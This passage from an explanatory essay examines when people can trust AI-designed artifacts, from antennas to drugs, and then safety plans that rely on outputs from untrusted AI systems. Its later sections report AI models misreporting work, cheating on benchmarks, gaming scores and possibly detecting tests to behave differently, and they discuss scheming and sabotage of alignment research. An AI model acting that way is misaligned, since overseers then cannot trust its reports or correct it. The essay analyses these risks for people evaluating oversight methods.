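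The planned orbit then changed, which changed the antenna's requirements. The team adjusted the scoring and ran the programs again. Lohn, Hornby and Linden report in *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* that the team built and tested prototypes of two new antennas within a month, and that NASA approved one for flight. They describe the antennas as the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

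Engineers could test the antenna even though none of them would have thought of its shape. They know the laws that govern antennas very well, so a simulation was a good guide to what a prototype would do. They could also measure how strongly the prototype transmitted in every direction, which is most of what an antenna does, and shake and heat it before launch. The behaviour of Thompson's circuit, however, depended on its surroundings. The score measured that behaviour in one room, and his colleagues could not have learned from it which features of the room the circuit needed.

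### Wireless chips that look random

Chips that send and receive radio signals depend on the exact shapes of the metal on them, and designing them is expensive and takes rare skills (Princeton University, 2025). Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton uses AI to work backwards from the desired behaviour to a shape that produces it. Wireless Design Online (2025) reports that this cut weeks of skilled work to hours and often produced chips that outperformed the best standard ones. The shapes look random, and Sengupta said that "humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better."

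A group at the University of Southern California has developed a method that designs chips in days instead of months, and the chips look like QR codes, according to USC Viterbi's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026).

Sengupta's remark needs some qualification. Nobody can look at one of these shapes and see why it works, but engineers understand the equations that govern it and can calculate the current at any point. They can also measure the finished chip's output across the whole range of frequencies it will use. They lack a short explanation that would let them improve the design by hand or guess how it would behave if they changed one part. Engineers may not have to give that up entirely. *K-TRAIL* (2026) cites an earlier Princeton method for designing amplifiers in a style that the user can adjust "from classical to non-intuitive".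 With a control like that, a customer could find out how much performance they would lose by choosing a more familiar design.

### The dispute over Google's chip layouts

A claim about a design *method* is much harder to test than a single design. In 2021 Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *Nature* that an AI system could arrange the large blocks of a chip in under six hours, as well as or better than human engineers. Google used the system's layouts in the chips that run its AI models.

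Other researchers had trouble confirming that the method beat the alternatives. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt it as closely as they could from the paper and the part of the code that Google had released. In 2023 they reported that an older search technique and a commercial tool usually did better. In a note added to the original paper, *Nature*'s editors said they were looking into concerns about it.

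Google's researchers replied that the test was unfair because the San Diego group had not trained the system on other chips beforehand, which was central to the method, and had used far less computing power. Critics answered that nobody outside Google could run the original comparison, because the company had not released the chip designs used in it. In 2024 *Nature* published an addendum from Google's researchers, who also released a pre-trained version of the system, by then called AlphaChip.

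Both sides could be right about what they measured. Before manufacture, engineers run standard programs that check whether signals will arrive in time and whether any wires conflict, and these checks work equally well on a layout from any source. The finished chips then have to run, so Google had good reason to trust its layouts whether or not its method was the best available. Another company deciding whether to buy or imitate the method needed a fair comparison, which required outsiders to be able to reproduce Google's work.

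### Detectors that exist only in simulation

Gravitational waves are tiny distortions of space from events such as collisions of black holes. LIGO, the American observatory that first detected them, splits laser light between two arms, each four kilometres long, and looks for changes in their length smaller than the width of a proton. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) used a program called Urania to look for better arrangements of lasers and mirrors. Even ten optical elements allow more than 100 million layouts.

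Urania starts with a grid of mirrors and beam splitters that can represent a huge number of layouts, depending on how much light each element lets through. It adjusts all the elements' settings to improve the simulated sensitivity, then removes elements that make no difference. About 1.5 million hours of processor time produced 50 designs that outperformed Voyager, a planned upgrade of LIGO, even when the researchers tuned Voyager for the same task. The best design for observing the aftermath of neutron-star collisions was on average 4.1 times as sensitive. A detector with 4.1 times the range covers about 69 times the volume of space, so it should record about 69 times as many collisions.

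The paper also reports that the search, as can happen in AI training, produced designs with flaws that the test missed. The simulation scores a design at 100 frequencies across the range of interest. When the researchers used fewer, the program found useless designs that were extremely sensitive only at the scored frequencies. The researchers also found that their simplified designs would have unacceptable thermal noise, the random jitter of warm mirror coatings, which the score did not include. They fixed this by requiring the light paths to be at least five metres long and running the optimisation again.

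Physicists have explained some of the designs. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, Rana Adhikari says that if a student had brought him one of them, he would have called it ridiculous. His team took months to work out that an extra three-kilometre loop for the light probably used a method of reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had proposed decades earlier and nobody had tried. In the paper, Krenn and colleagues explain three of the 50 designs. One uses 10-gram mirrors, which the light pushes about, to amplify the signal a thousandfold while adding little noise.

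Making a design understandable can reduce its performance. For the neutron-star detector, the researchers deliberately accepted half the sensitivity for a simpler layout. Many of the other designs' tricks were "still completely alien" to the researchers in 2025, according to the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light's *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events*. In *Computational Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Klimesch and Krenn expect people to need new tools to understand such designs.

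Krenn's group has had more success with smaller experiments. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, say that a computer-designed experiment usually takes weeks to understand. They adopt the philosopher Henk de Regt's standard that scientists understand something if they can recognise its consequences without doing the full calculation. Krenn's program Theseus represents experiments as simple diagrams and prunes them heavily. People can usually understand the results at once, and in one case they saw why a design worked and extended it to a more general problem.

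Other laboratories have built many of these smaller experiments. One was a new way to *entangle* two particles that have never interacted, linking their measured properties even at a distance. Krenn was at first "convinced that it must be wrong". A separate mathematical analysis showed that it should work, and a team in China confirmed it experimentally in December 2024.

A new gravitational wave detector like LIGO is harder to check than a wireless chip. Construction of LIGO began in 1994, and it made its first detection in 2015. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design* lists several effects that the simulation does not yet cover, including errors in keeping the mirrors aligned, and adds that some beam splitters would have to meet their specified reflectivity to within about 0.1 percent. A faster approximate model can propose more designs, as in *Neural surrogates for designing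 gravitational wave detectors* (2025), but the slower simulator still has to confirm them, and neither accounts for effects that physicists overlooked. An explanation is more useful for a detector than for a chip because someone who knows why a design should work can look for neglected effects that would spoil it before construction begins.

### Proteins that stick and drugs that work

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, from November 2026, reports laboratory tests of small proteins meant to bind five targets. GPT-6.2 designed their three-dimensional shapes, then specialised biology models supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which candidates to make. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9 percent) bound their targets, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reported 19 percent,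 but its targets were partly different.

Results differed widely between targets. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) reports 18 successes for one target, 8, 5 and 3 for the next three, and only one for the last. In a second round, the model had the easier job of rewriting parts of antibodies that already worked. In one set, 128 of 182 redesigned sequences (70 percent) bound their target, as did 179 of 272 (66 percent) in another.

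A low success rate matters little when a reliable test can pick out the successes cheaply and the failures do no harm. A bridge designer whose work failed nine times in ten would kill people, but a protein that fails this test just doesn't bind to its target, and the laboratory throws it away. At the average success rate, making 20 designs gives about a 90 percent chance that at least one will bind. If the designs were split evenly between targets, the hardest target would need nearly 150 for the same chance, which is still practical.

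But a protein that binds to its target must pass further tests before it can be used as a medicine. As oaoage notes, these check whether it binds only to that target, remains stable, has the intended biological effect and is safe. Each test is slower than the last, and the final ones must be done in people.

Drugs from AI design programs have been going through those later stages for several years. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) found that 21 of 24 such molecules had succeeded in Phase I, which mainly tests safety in a small group, well above the usual rate. In Phase II, which looks for signs that the drug works, only 4 of 10 succeeded, about the same as for other drugs. The numbers are small and depend on which drugs count as discovered by AI, but they suggest that AI had become good at designing molecules that the body tolerates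 and was no better than people at choosing which biological process to target.

The best-known example is rentosertib, an experimental drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target and design the molecule. In a trial of 71 patients, published in 2025, average lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres over 12 weeks in the highest-dose group and fell by 20 millilitres in the placebo group. Each group had fewer than 20 people, so a much larger trial is needed to show whether the drug slows the disease.

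In December 2025, Takeda reported success in large Phase III trials of its psoriasis pill zasocitinib, which came partly out of computer simulation and machine learning. Other candidates have failed, including Recursion's most advanced drug, which the company dropped in 2025 after early signs of benefit disappeared with longer treatment. None of these trials was easier or harder because an AI system had proposed the molecule. Regulators do not require a known mechanism for either human-designed or AI-designed drugs, so they could judge both by the same evidence.

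### Forecasts that anyone can mark

Google DeepMind's hurricane model learned from records of past weather and of nearly 5,000 tropical cyclones. Conventional models calculate the movement of air and heat from the laws of physics, but this one makes predictions from patterns in its training data. Nobody can fully explain a particular forecast. The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025 and now ranks DeepMind's among its best tools. AFP reported in November 2026 that the DeepMind model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones.

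In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry compared DeepMind's model with the National Hurricane Center's official forecasts for the season up to 6 September. The model predicted the paths of storms better, by up to 30 percent at five days, and predicted their strength about as well.

Storm forecasting offers unusually good conditions for learning whether to trust a system that nobody understands. Forecasters issue a new prediction every six hours, so a storm that lasts a week yields 28 of them. Within days, they can measure each prediction's error against the actual storm, which the prediction's producer cannot influence. Meteorologists could run the model beside the official forecast for as long as they liked before anybody relied on it, so a bad forecast during the trial hurt no one. The trial was also identical to real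 use, since the model received the same data in both.

The forecasts provide less evidence than their number suggests, because predictions for the same storm tend to share errors. A typical Atlantic season has about 14 named storms, and only a few strengthen explosively just before reaching land, when a forecasting mistake is deadliest. Good average accuracy is also weak evidence that the model can forecast a storm unlike any in its training data. Human forecasters therefore keep comparing the model with others, including some based on physics, and still decide what to tell the public. If the models disagree sharply, forecasters know that one of them may be wrong.

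### When passing a test is enough

These cases differ most in how much people can learn from a trial before they depend on the result.

| Artifact | How long a trial takes | How a failure shows | How close the trial is to real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane forecast | Days | The storm goes elsewhere | Identical |
| Wireless chip | Months, mostly for manufacture | Poor measurements on a bench | Very close |
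| Binding protein | Weeks | It does not stick | Far from use as a medicine |
| Drug | Years | Patients get worse or have side effects | Close, but with fewer people and less time |
| Gravitational-wave detector | Decades | Too much noise to see a signal | No full-scale trial yet |

Cheap trials matter because reassurance about rare failures takes a great many of them. If the true rate of failure is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent gives, to a close approximation,

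$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial is seriously harmed, a doctor can be fairly confident that the drug seriously harms fewer than one person in 1,000. But if 10 million people then take it, almost 10,000 of them could still be seriously harmed. Running a thousand trials is easy for a chip but impractical for a gravitational-wave observatory, because nobody will build a thousand of them.

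People also have to be able to recognise a failure when it happens. The painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, went on sale in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a trial showed that long-term use raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. By then tens of millions of people had taken it. Heart attacks are common, so a doctor who saw one in a patient on the drug had little reason to suspect the drug. The harm became clear only when researchers compared large groups over a long time. An AI design that slowly causes a common kind of harm can likewise stay in use for years before people recognise the harm.

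Thompson's circuit and the accidental radio show why the trial has to resemble real use, even in features that nobody thinks to mention. Because it is often hard to know in advance which features matter, it helps to test in several places with different equipment and people. A design that depends on something peculiar to one laboratory will then fail in the others.

Accepting a design on test results assumes that it behaves the same way when it is not being tested. From 2009 Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected an official emissions test, partly from the steering wheel not moving, and switched the pollution controls fully on. On the road some models emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Repeating the official test would have given the same false result. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by putting measuring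 equipment in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

The software in those cars followed a few fixed rules, but an AI system that can reason about its situation could detect a test from much subtler clues. Test results are therefore the strongest evidence for artifacts that cannot detect a test. An antenna's shape cannot respond to being tested. Neither can a drug molecule, though a producer who knew how long the trials would last could design one whose harm appeared only after they ended. Programs and AI agents are the hardest to test, and testers have to hide the test or measure real use, as the West Virginia researchers did.

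### Releasing in stages, and what stages cannot catch

When only real use can fully test a design, people can start by using it on a small scale. Drug developers start with a few dozen volunteers and end with thousands of patients. Suppose a product seriously harms one user in 10,000, and its maker releases it first to 100 people, then 1,000, then 100,000 and finally a million. The first two stages will probably reveal nothing, since the chance of a case is about 1 percent in the first and 10 percent in the second. The third should produce about ten cases. If someone notices them and stops the release, about ten people are harmed instead of a hundred or more.

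This calculation holds only if the harm appears before the next stage begins. If each stage lasts a month and the damage takes five years to appear, all one million users will have the product before anyone falls ill. As with software patches, a staged release gives little protection against a planted flaw that activates only after full release.

Releasing something in stages also limits harm only if the maker can stop its spread. In 1935 Australian officials brought about 100 cane toads from Hawaii to eat the beetles damaging sugar cane, bred them and released the young. The toads did little to the beetles, but their poison killed native predators, and Australia is now thought to have more than 200 million toads. Starting with a small number didn't limit the harm because the toads multiplied on their own. The same would be true of an engineered microbe, or of any program that could copy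 itself faster than people could delete it.

The first serious failure of such things may be irreversible, and a long run of successful tests in closed conditions cannot rule it out. People can sometimes change the artifact so that a mistake is recoverable. For example, governments control some insect pests by releasing males sterilized with radiation, which leave no descendants. A trial with a sterile version of a new organism would show whether it eats the right beetles, but not what a fertile population would do over fifty years. Before the trial, someone would also have to check that the organism was sterile, using a test they did understand.

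## Plans that rely on trustworthy outputs from untrusted AI systems

Several plans for using very capable AI depend on the fact that a written answer does nothing until somebody acts on it. People keep the system confined, release only its outputs, and judge each output before they use it. The plans differ in the kind of output they release and in what people have to do with it.

### Systems that only answer questions

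In AI safety, an *oracle* is a system that only answers questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed the idea in 2012. The safety of relying on an oracle depends on the question, although this looks like the most modest plan because people still take every action themselves. People can check the factors of a number by multiplying them, but if they ask how to build a cheap fusion reactor, confining the oracle does nothing to make the reactor it designs safe.

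Forecasts can change the outcomes they predict, because people react to them. If an oracle predicts a run on a bank, customers may rush to withdraw their money and make the prediction come true. Armstrong later suggested a way to remove the incentive for self-fulfilling predictions. A computer picks a small random share of the answers, perhaps one in a hundred, and seals them before anybody reads them. It scores only the sealed answers, by comparing them with what happens. A system designed only to maximize its score then does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its answer.

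This method works only if a machine can measure the outcome without anyone reading the answer. A reactor design could not be scored this way, because someone has to read it to build the reactor. The method also assumes that the system optimizes only for its score, which people cannot confirm about a system they don't trust.

Armstrong also considered letting the system choose only from a list written by people. A choice among eight options carries three bits of information, far too little for the system to pass on a design of its own. But the system could still pick the worst option, and its users would get no new ideas from it.

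People who use an oracle always have to check its answer and deploy it. If the answer is a design, they also have to reproduce it, and they need to understand it to use it in conditions they haven't tested. Complexity theory is the best guide to questions whose answers come with certificates. For forecasts, a long record like that of DeepMind's hurricane model is more useful. Most other questions resemble those in the experiments with weaker judges, where people working with an AI system sometimes did worse than if they had always accepted its answer.

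### Yudkowsky's argument about pivotal outputs

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, argued in 2022 that the AI outputs people could safely check would not be powerful enough to save them.

1. The ability to build dangerous AI will spread. Yudkowsky expected that two years after the first developer could destroy the world, about five others could too. A developer who builds only a weak, safe system leaves this danger in place.
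2. Somebody therefore has to use AI for a *pivotal act*, one large enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous system. His usual example is destroying all the world's graphics processors, the chips used to train AI. He doesn't recommend this, and uses it only to indicate how powerful the system would have to be.
3. If people already knew how to carry out such an act, they could do it now. A system that makes it possible must know things about the world that they don't.
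4. People who lack that knowledge cannot work out everything the plan would do, so they cannot tell a safe plan from a disastrous one by examining it.
5. They cannot learn from a failed attempt either, because nobody would survive it.

People would have to check such an output, understand it well enough to foresee its side effects, and deploy it at full scale on the first attempt. If it were a design for machines, they would also have to reproduce it. The householder with the air conditioner could at least switch it on and see what happened. People usually rely on trials of that kind to accept drugs and antennas they can't fully explain, but such trials would be of little use here.

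The fourth step is the weakest. People can check some things they don't know how to produce. Nobody could have written the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but people confirmed it in a day by using software and briefly reading the statement. To rule out every checkable output, Yudkowsky also needs to show that no output that has an exact specification, or that people can test safely on a small scale, would be enough.

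Yudkowsky's argument that checkable outputs are not pivotal is plausible for theorems, since a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not stop anybody from building AI. It is less clear for physical devices. Suppose an AI system designed a tamper-proof meter that showed what a computer chip was being used for. Governments could build thousands of these meters and pay experts to try to break them before relying on them to enforce a treaty on AI. The meter would not be pivotal by itself, because governments would still have to agree on the treaty. Yudkowsky thought that restraint by the leading developers would only buy time unless progress in hardware and software stopped everywhere, so his argument depends as much on his view of politics as on his view of what humans can check.

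### Proofs about a model of the world

If people cannot trace the consequences of a plan themselves, they might ask for a proof that the consequences are acceptable. This is the aim of *guaranteed safe AI*, which Dalrymple and co-authors, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). The approach has three parts:

- A *world model* describes in mathematical terms how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
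- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a certificate that the outputs meet the specification if the world model is right. The certificate may be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

Suppose an AI system writes the program that controls an insulin pump. The world model would contain equations for how blood sugar responds to insulin, food and exercise. The specification would require blood sugar to stay above a dangerously low level, and the verifier would have to prove that the program meets this requirement for every combination of food and exercise the model allows. People would not need to trust the AI system or understand its program. But kidney disease slows the removal of insulin from the body, and if the model left out this effect, the proof would not guarantee safety for patients with the disease.

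Let $\varepsilon$ be the proven limit on the probability of harm when the model is adequate, and $\delta$ the probability that the model leaves out something important. Then

$$P(\text{harm}) \le \varepsilon + \delta$$

If the proof limits the risk to one in a million but the model it relies on has a 5 percent chance of a serious omission, people can only be sure that the risk is at most about 5 percent. Improving the model would lower that limit far more than improving the proof would. The seL4 proofs had the same weakness, since they left out the processor behavior that Spectre and Meltdown exploited.

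When a process is only partly understood, the model can include several rival accounts of it, and the verifier can require the output to be safe under all of them. This makes the guarantee more reliable, but the verifier will also reject more outputs that are actually safe.

The approach answers only part of Yudkowsky's argument. If a plan works through a mechanism missing from the world model, the verifier cannot prove that the plan is safe and will reject it. To get the plan accepted, somebody has to add the mechanism to the model, and for a very advanced plan that would probably be the AI system. People would then have to judge a scientific theory written by the system they don't trust. They could test the theory's predictions in experiments they chose themselves, which is an advantage over judging the plan by reading it. But an unprecedented plan might create conditions that no experiment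 had covered.

The recipients have to understand and check the world model and the specification, then deploy the result. They need to reproduce the output only if it is a design. The most relevant evidence comes from verified software and from designs that people have tested against simulations. Antennas are a favourable case because the equations for them are better than any that anyone has for an ecosystem or an economy.

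### Alignment research as the output

In his 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano objected to the whole idea of a pivotal act. He argued that AI systems could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, none of them decisive, such as advancing alignment research or demonstrating the risks so clearly that developers and governments took them seriously. Yudkowsky's argument implies that people could not verify an AI system's contributions to alignment research either. Christiano thought this was probably wrong, because it conflicts with experience in almost every field of research and development.

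Alignment research has some advantages over a plan to destroy chips. Researchers can read a proposed training method, ask for a clearer explanation if they don't follow it, try it on existing models and drop it if it fails. But Yudkowsky worries that the method eventually has to work on a system much more capable than any they tried it on, and he expects some problems to appear only in such a system. Thompson's circuit had a similar weakness. It worked perfectly at the temperatures it had been exposed to and failed outside them.

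According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano is confident in checking but now thinks that no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The hope is that AI systems will work out the solution while they are rapidly improving. That makes the quality of their alignment research, and people's ability to judge it, more important.

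Yudkowsky debated the subject for 90 minutes in August 2026 with Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent AI safety via debate and is now chief scientist of Resolution, a new research organisation. The LessWrong user gustaf published the text as *Transcript* (2026). They began by taking turns to state beliefs that the other might reject, and the other showed how strongly he disagreed. Yudkowsky said he expected that neither current human institutions nor anything close to them could align superintelligence, and Irving strongly disagreed. They then discussed how Resolution's work might help, and spent much of their time on scalable oversight.

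In an interview that Tom Reed recorded for 80,000 Hours that June, Irving described AI companies' current strategy as a mixture of training models to have a good character, having them help supervise their own training, and watching them closely. He thought this could work but that nobody had a strong argument that it would. He also thought the right time to slow down had already passed.

His main concern is that almost all the evidence comes from models that are still below human level in many ways, and he expects conditions to change sharply above that level. He gave the example of Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot he worked on. Researchers had trained it to answer factual questions without making racist remarks, but when they also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. Current models also lose accuracy after a few turns of adversarial argument, whereas people can debate for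 hours. Experiments with current models therefore cannot show what happens in long debates between much stronger systems.

Irving told 80,000 Hours that there is still no good solution to obfuscated arguments, where neither debater can locate the flaw. He helped design a version of debate with a prover and an estimator, but it avoids the problem only when the argument is stable. Resolution hopes to show, with mathematics and small experiments, which oversight methods fail against a particular obstacle and which do not. Irving and Yudkowsky both doubt that present methods are enough, but they disagree about whether people can find better ones.

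If Irving's approach succeeds, people would have to judge the procedure that trains and supervises AI systems doing research, rather than every piece of research they produce. That is a smaller task because one theorem about a procedure could cover many outputs, but people would still need evidence that real AI systems meet the theorem's assumptions.

### Which research people can check

Supporters of automated alignment research favor it because there may be too much work for people to do themselves. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that learning to build superintelligence safely could take a huge amount of difficult work, perhaps in a very short time. Human researchers are scarce and slow. In a talk, *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, he adds that a little human work might turn out to be enough, but that he doesn't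 want to rely on that.

Carlsmith's first goal is an AI system that does alignment research at least as well as top human experts and that people can safely use. He calls this an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term he takes from the AI safety researcher Jan Leike. With it, people could do at least as well as they would have alone, but much faster.

Some kinds of research are harder to check than others. Researchers can check *empirical* research with experiments. To test an AI-generated claim that a new training method makes a model more honest, for example, they can train a model that way and measure the result. They can check formal work with proofs. *Conceptual* research covers questions that neither experiments nor proofs can settle directly, such as whether good behaviour in tests is a reason to expect good behaviour from a system that could seize power. Researchers can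 only argue about such questions and judge one another's arguments.

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* proposes starting with research that is easier to check. Automated researchers would run many experiments on methods for evaluating AI work, and people could later use the best methods to judge conceptual research. These include methods that examine the output, such as scalable oversight, and methods that examine the process behind it, such as looking inside the model or studying how its training carries over to new tasks.

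But experiments also depend on conceptual judgement. A comment in the LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* gives the example of a researcher asking whether an experiment measures what it is supposed to. If ordinary science depends heavily on such judgement, developers cannot make a good automated scientist just by rewarding successful experiments and proofs, unless the judgement happens to develop anyway. The comment also offers a reason for hope, which is that companies want AI systems that are good at ordinary science and so have a commercial reason to improve the same judgement that alignment research needs.

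This plan requires all four uses. Developers have to check a finding, understand it well enough to adapt it to the next model, reproduce it by training that model themselves, and then deploy the model. Reproduction is probably the easiest, because most of the output is code and data that run on the developer's own computers and nothing has to be manufactured. The experiments with weaker judges and the studies of code review are most relevant to checking.

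### False assurance without deception

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that people could end up with a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if the automated researchers were not *scheming*, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal. The paper sets aside the possibility, which AI safety researchers often worry about, that an automated researcher would sabotage its work on purpose. All four authors, including Irving, wrote it at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

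One plan uses a series of AI systems, each of which helps people decide whether the next is safe. Each round produces an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the next system is not scheming. If the estimate is reassuring, developers deploy that system and use it to help assess its successor. Errors can build up across rounds. If each assessment independently had a 2 percent chance of being badly wrong, the chance of at least one bad assessment in ten rounds would be about 18 percent.

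Two parts of this work are especially hard to supervise. The first is judging how much researchers can learn about a dangerous system from substitutes, such as honesty tests or smaller models with deliberately introduced faults. They rely on substitutes because they cannot put the real system in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does. The second is combining many findings into one estimate, which can go wrong even when every finding is correct.

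Suppose a system has an even chance of scheming before any research is done, and ten papers then report reassuring results. Each result would appear 90 percent of the time if the system were safe, and 30 percent of the time if it were scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 1 in 59,000.

Now suppose that all ten papers rely on one assumption about how AI systems behave. It has a 20 percent chance of being false, and if it is false, a scheming system would produce reassuring results as often as a safe one. The chance of scheming is then

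$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9^{10} + 0.8 \times 0.3^{10}}{0.2 \times 0.9^{10} + 0.8 \times 0.3^{10} + 0.9^{10}} \approx \frac{1}{6}$$

A hundred more papers with the same assumption would leave it at about one in six. No paper contains a mistake beyond its stated uncertainty, so a reviewer who checked them one at a time would find nothing wrong.

Human researchers share assumptions too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with AI. Copies of one model have the same training, so they tend to make the same errors. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. AI systems also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an AI doing research might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. The amount of research that AI systems produce also puts reviewers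 under pressure to hurry, and reviewers may eventually be unable to follow some of the arguments.

Models already misreport their work. The paper cites developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29 percent of the time. Reviewers can catch many such cases fairly easily today, but the paper is concerned about later work that is harder to verify.

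Science usually recovers from errors of judgement because later experiments expose them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance, the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory led physicists to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research cannot rely on this kind of correction, because the experiment that exposes a mistake may be the deployment of a dangerous system. Their warning matters most for the first system that could do irreparable harm. If people misjudged a moderately capable system, they could discover the mistake through an incident they survive and learn from it.

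One remedy is to train AI systems that do research on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over to harder ones. For example, developers could train a system to predict the results of existing honesty tests, then ask it to design a better test. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, learning to predict their results won't teach the system to measure it either. Another remedy is to break a hard judgement into smaller ones that are easier for people to check. Some of these will still be difficult, though, and current scalable oversight methods have no good way to recombine answers that depend on one another. The paper also suggests having AI systems condense a large body of research into a few highly informative new studies, which people could examine properly.

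The paper shows how false assurance could arise but doesn't estimate how likely it is. AI research might also compare better with human research in practice than the paper suggests. AI labor could be plentiful enough to assign some systems to attack the assumptions that the others share, which human researchers seldom have time to do. This would help mainly with assumptions that someone has already noticed.

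### Anthropic's automated researchers

In August 2026 Anthropic published a trial of automated alignment research on problems that are easier to score. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions, power seeking and helping with harmful requests. They cite Bowkis and colleagues' argument as a reason for choosing these tasks, because a benchmark measures whether a fix works and the result doesn't depend on a fallible human reviewer.

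Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, wrote a short paper describing its proposed method, and then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor. It had to write the paper before seeing any results, so it could not adjust its reasoning to fit them. Another copy of Claude compared the paper with the code and rejected the proposal if they differed in any important way.

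Each problem had between three and five benchmarks. For each one, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the new method closed:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{original score}}{1 - \text{original score}}$$

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.9 would have closed 75 percent of the gap. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of these figures, which is their product raised to the appropriate root. It falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent could not succeed by doing very well on one and neglecting the rest.

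The agents improved the models on all ten problems. For each problem, their top-ranked methods also beat the untrained models on an additional benchmark that the agents never saw. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in technical AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception, and the human researchers closed 20 percent.

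The agents had an advantage because they could repeatedly test and improve their ideas, while the human researchers could not see how theirs performed. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be partly luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the results as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

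A second result may matter more for that division. The researchers started 30 new runs from the human ideas and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so the researchers detected no benefit from experienced people's guidance on problems that already have good benchmarks.

The checks were unusually thorough, but each left something out.

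| Check | What it covered | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks the agents tried to improve | Ten familiar kinds of bad behaviour | Failures that are new, rare or have no benchmark |
| A benchmark the agents never saw | Whether the fix carried over to a related test | Whether it would survive extensive later training |
| Simulated conversations of up to five turns | Bad behaviour in new scenarios | Failures that emerge over days of independent work |
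| Three tests of general ability | School mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions | Other abilities, and drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points |

The item in the last row had a visible effect: scores for following instructions fell on all ten problems, by about 10 to 12 points on five of them, but the methods still passed. Claude models also did the research, approved the code, and conducted and judged the simulated conversations. A blind spot they share could therefore have affected several checks at once, although the public benchmarks provided some independent evidence.

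The researchers also found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In most of these, the agent trained the same model again to try to get a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the figure includes only the cheating that another AI system detected, and the researchers note that their agents were not trying hard to hide it.

In a test closer to the situation Bowkis and colleagues describe, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, it had raised the model's alignment score to 65 percent. The released version, which went through Anthropic's full training, scored 72 percent. The test shows that a weaker system can improve a somewhat stronger one when people have a score they accept, but not that the score would detect a dangerous goal in a far more capable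 system. A later version of the paper has a narrower title that refers to "well-characterized" alignment failures.

People may also struggle to follow what automated researchers have done. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at Arcadia Impact, an organisation that works on AI safety. Each run produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes, full of jargon, and researchers who read them often formed wrong impressions. The agents also pursued scores in ways that missed the point of the task, and sometimes cheated openly. Three projects are too few to show how common these problems are, but they suggest that publishing a complete record of the work is not enough for people to check it.

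### Keeping the strongest models inside the company

In November 2026 Axios reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The public would never use such a model directly but might still benefit from the drugs, proofs or software it helped produce. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

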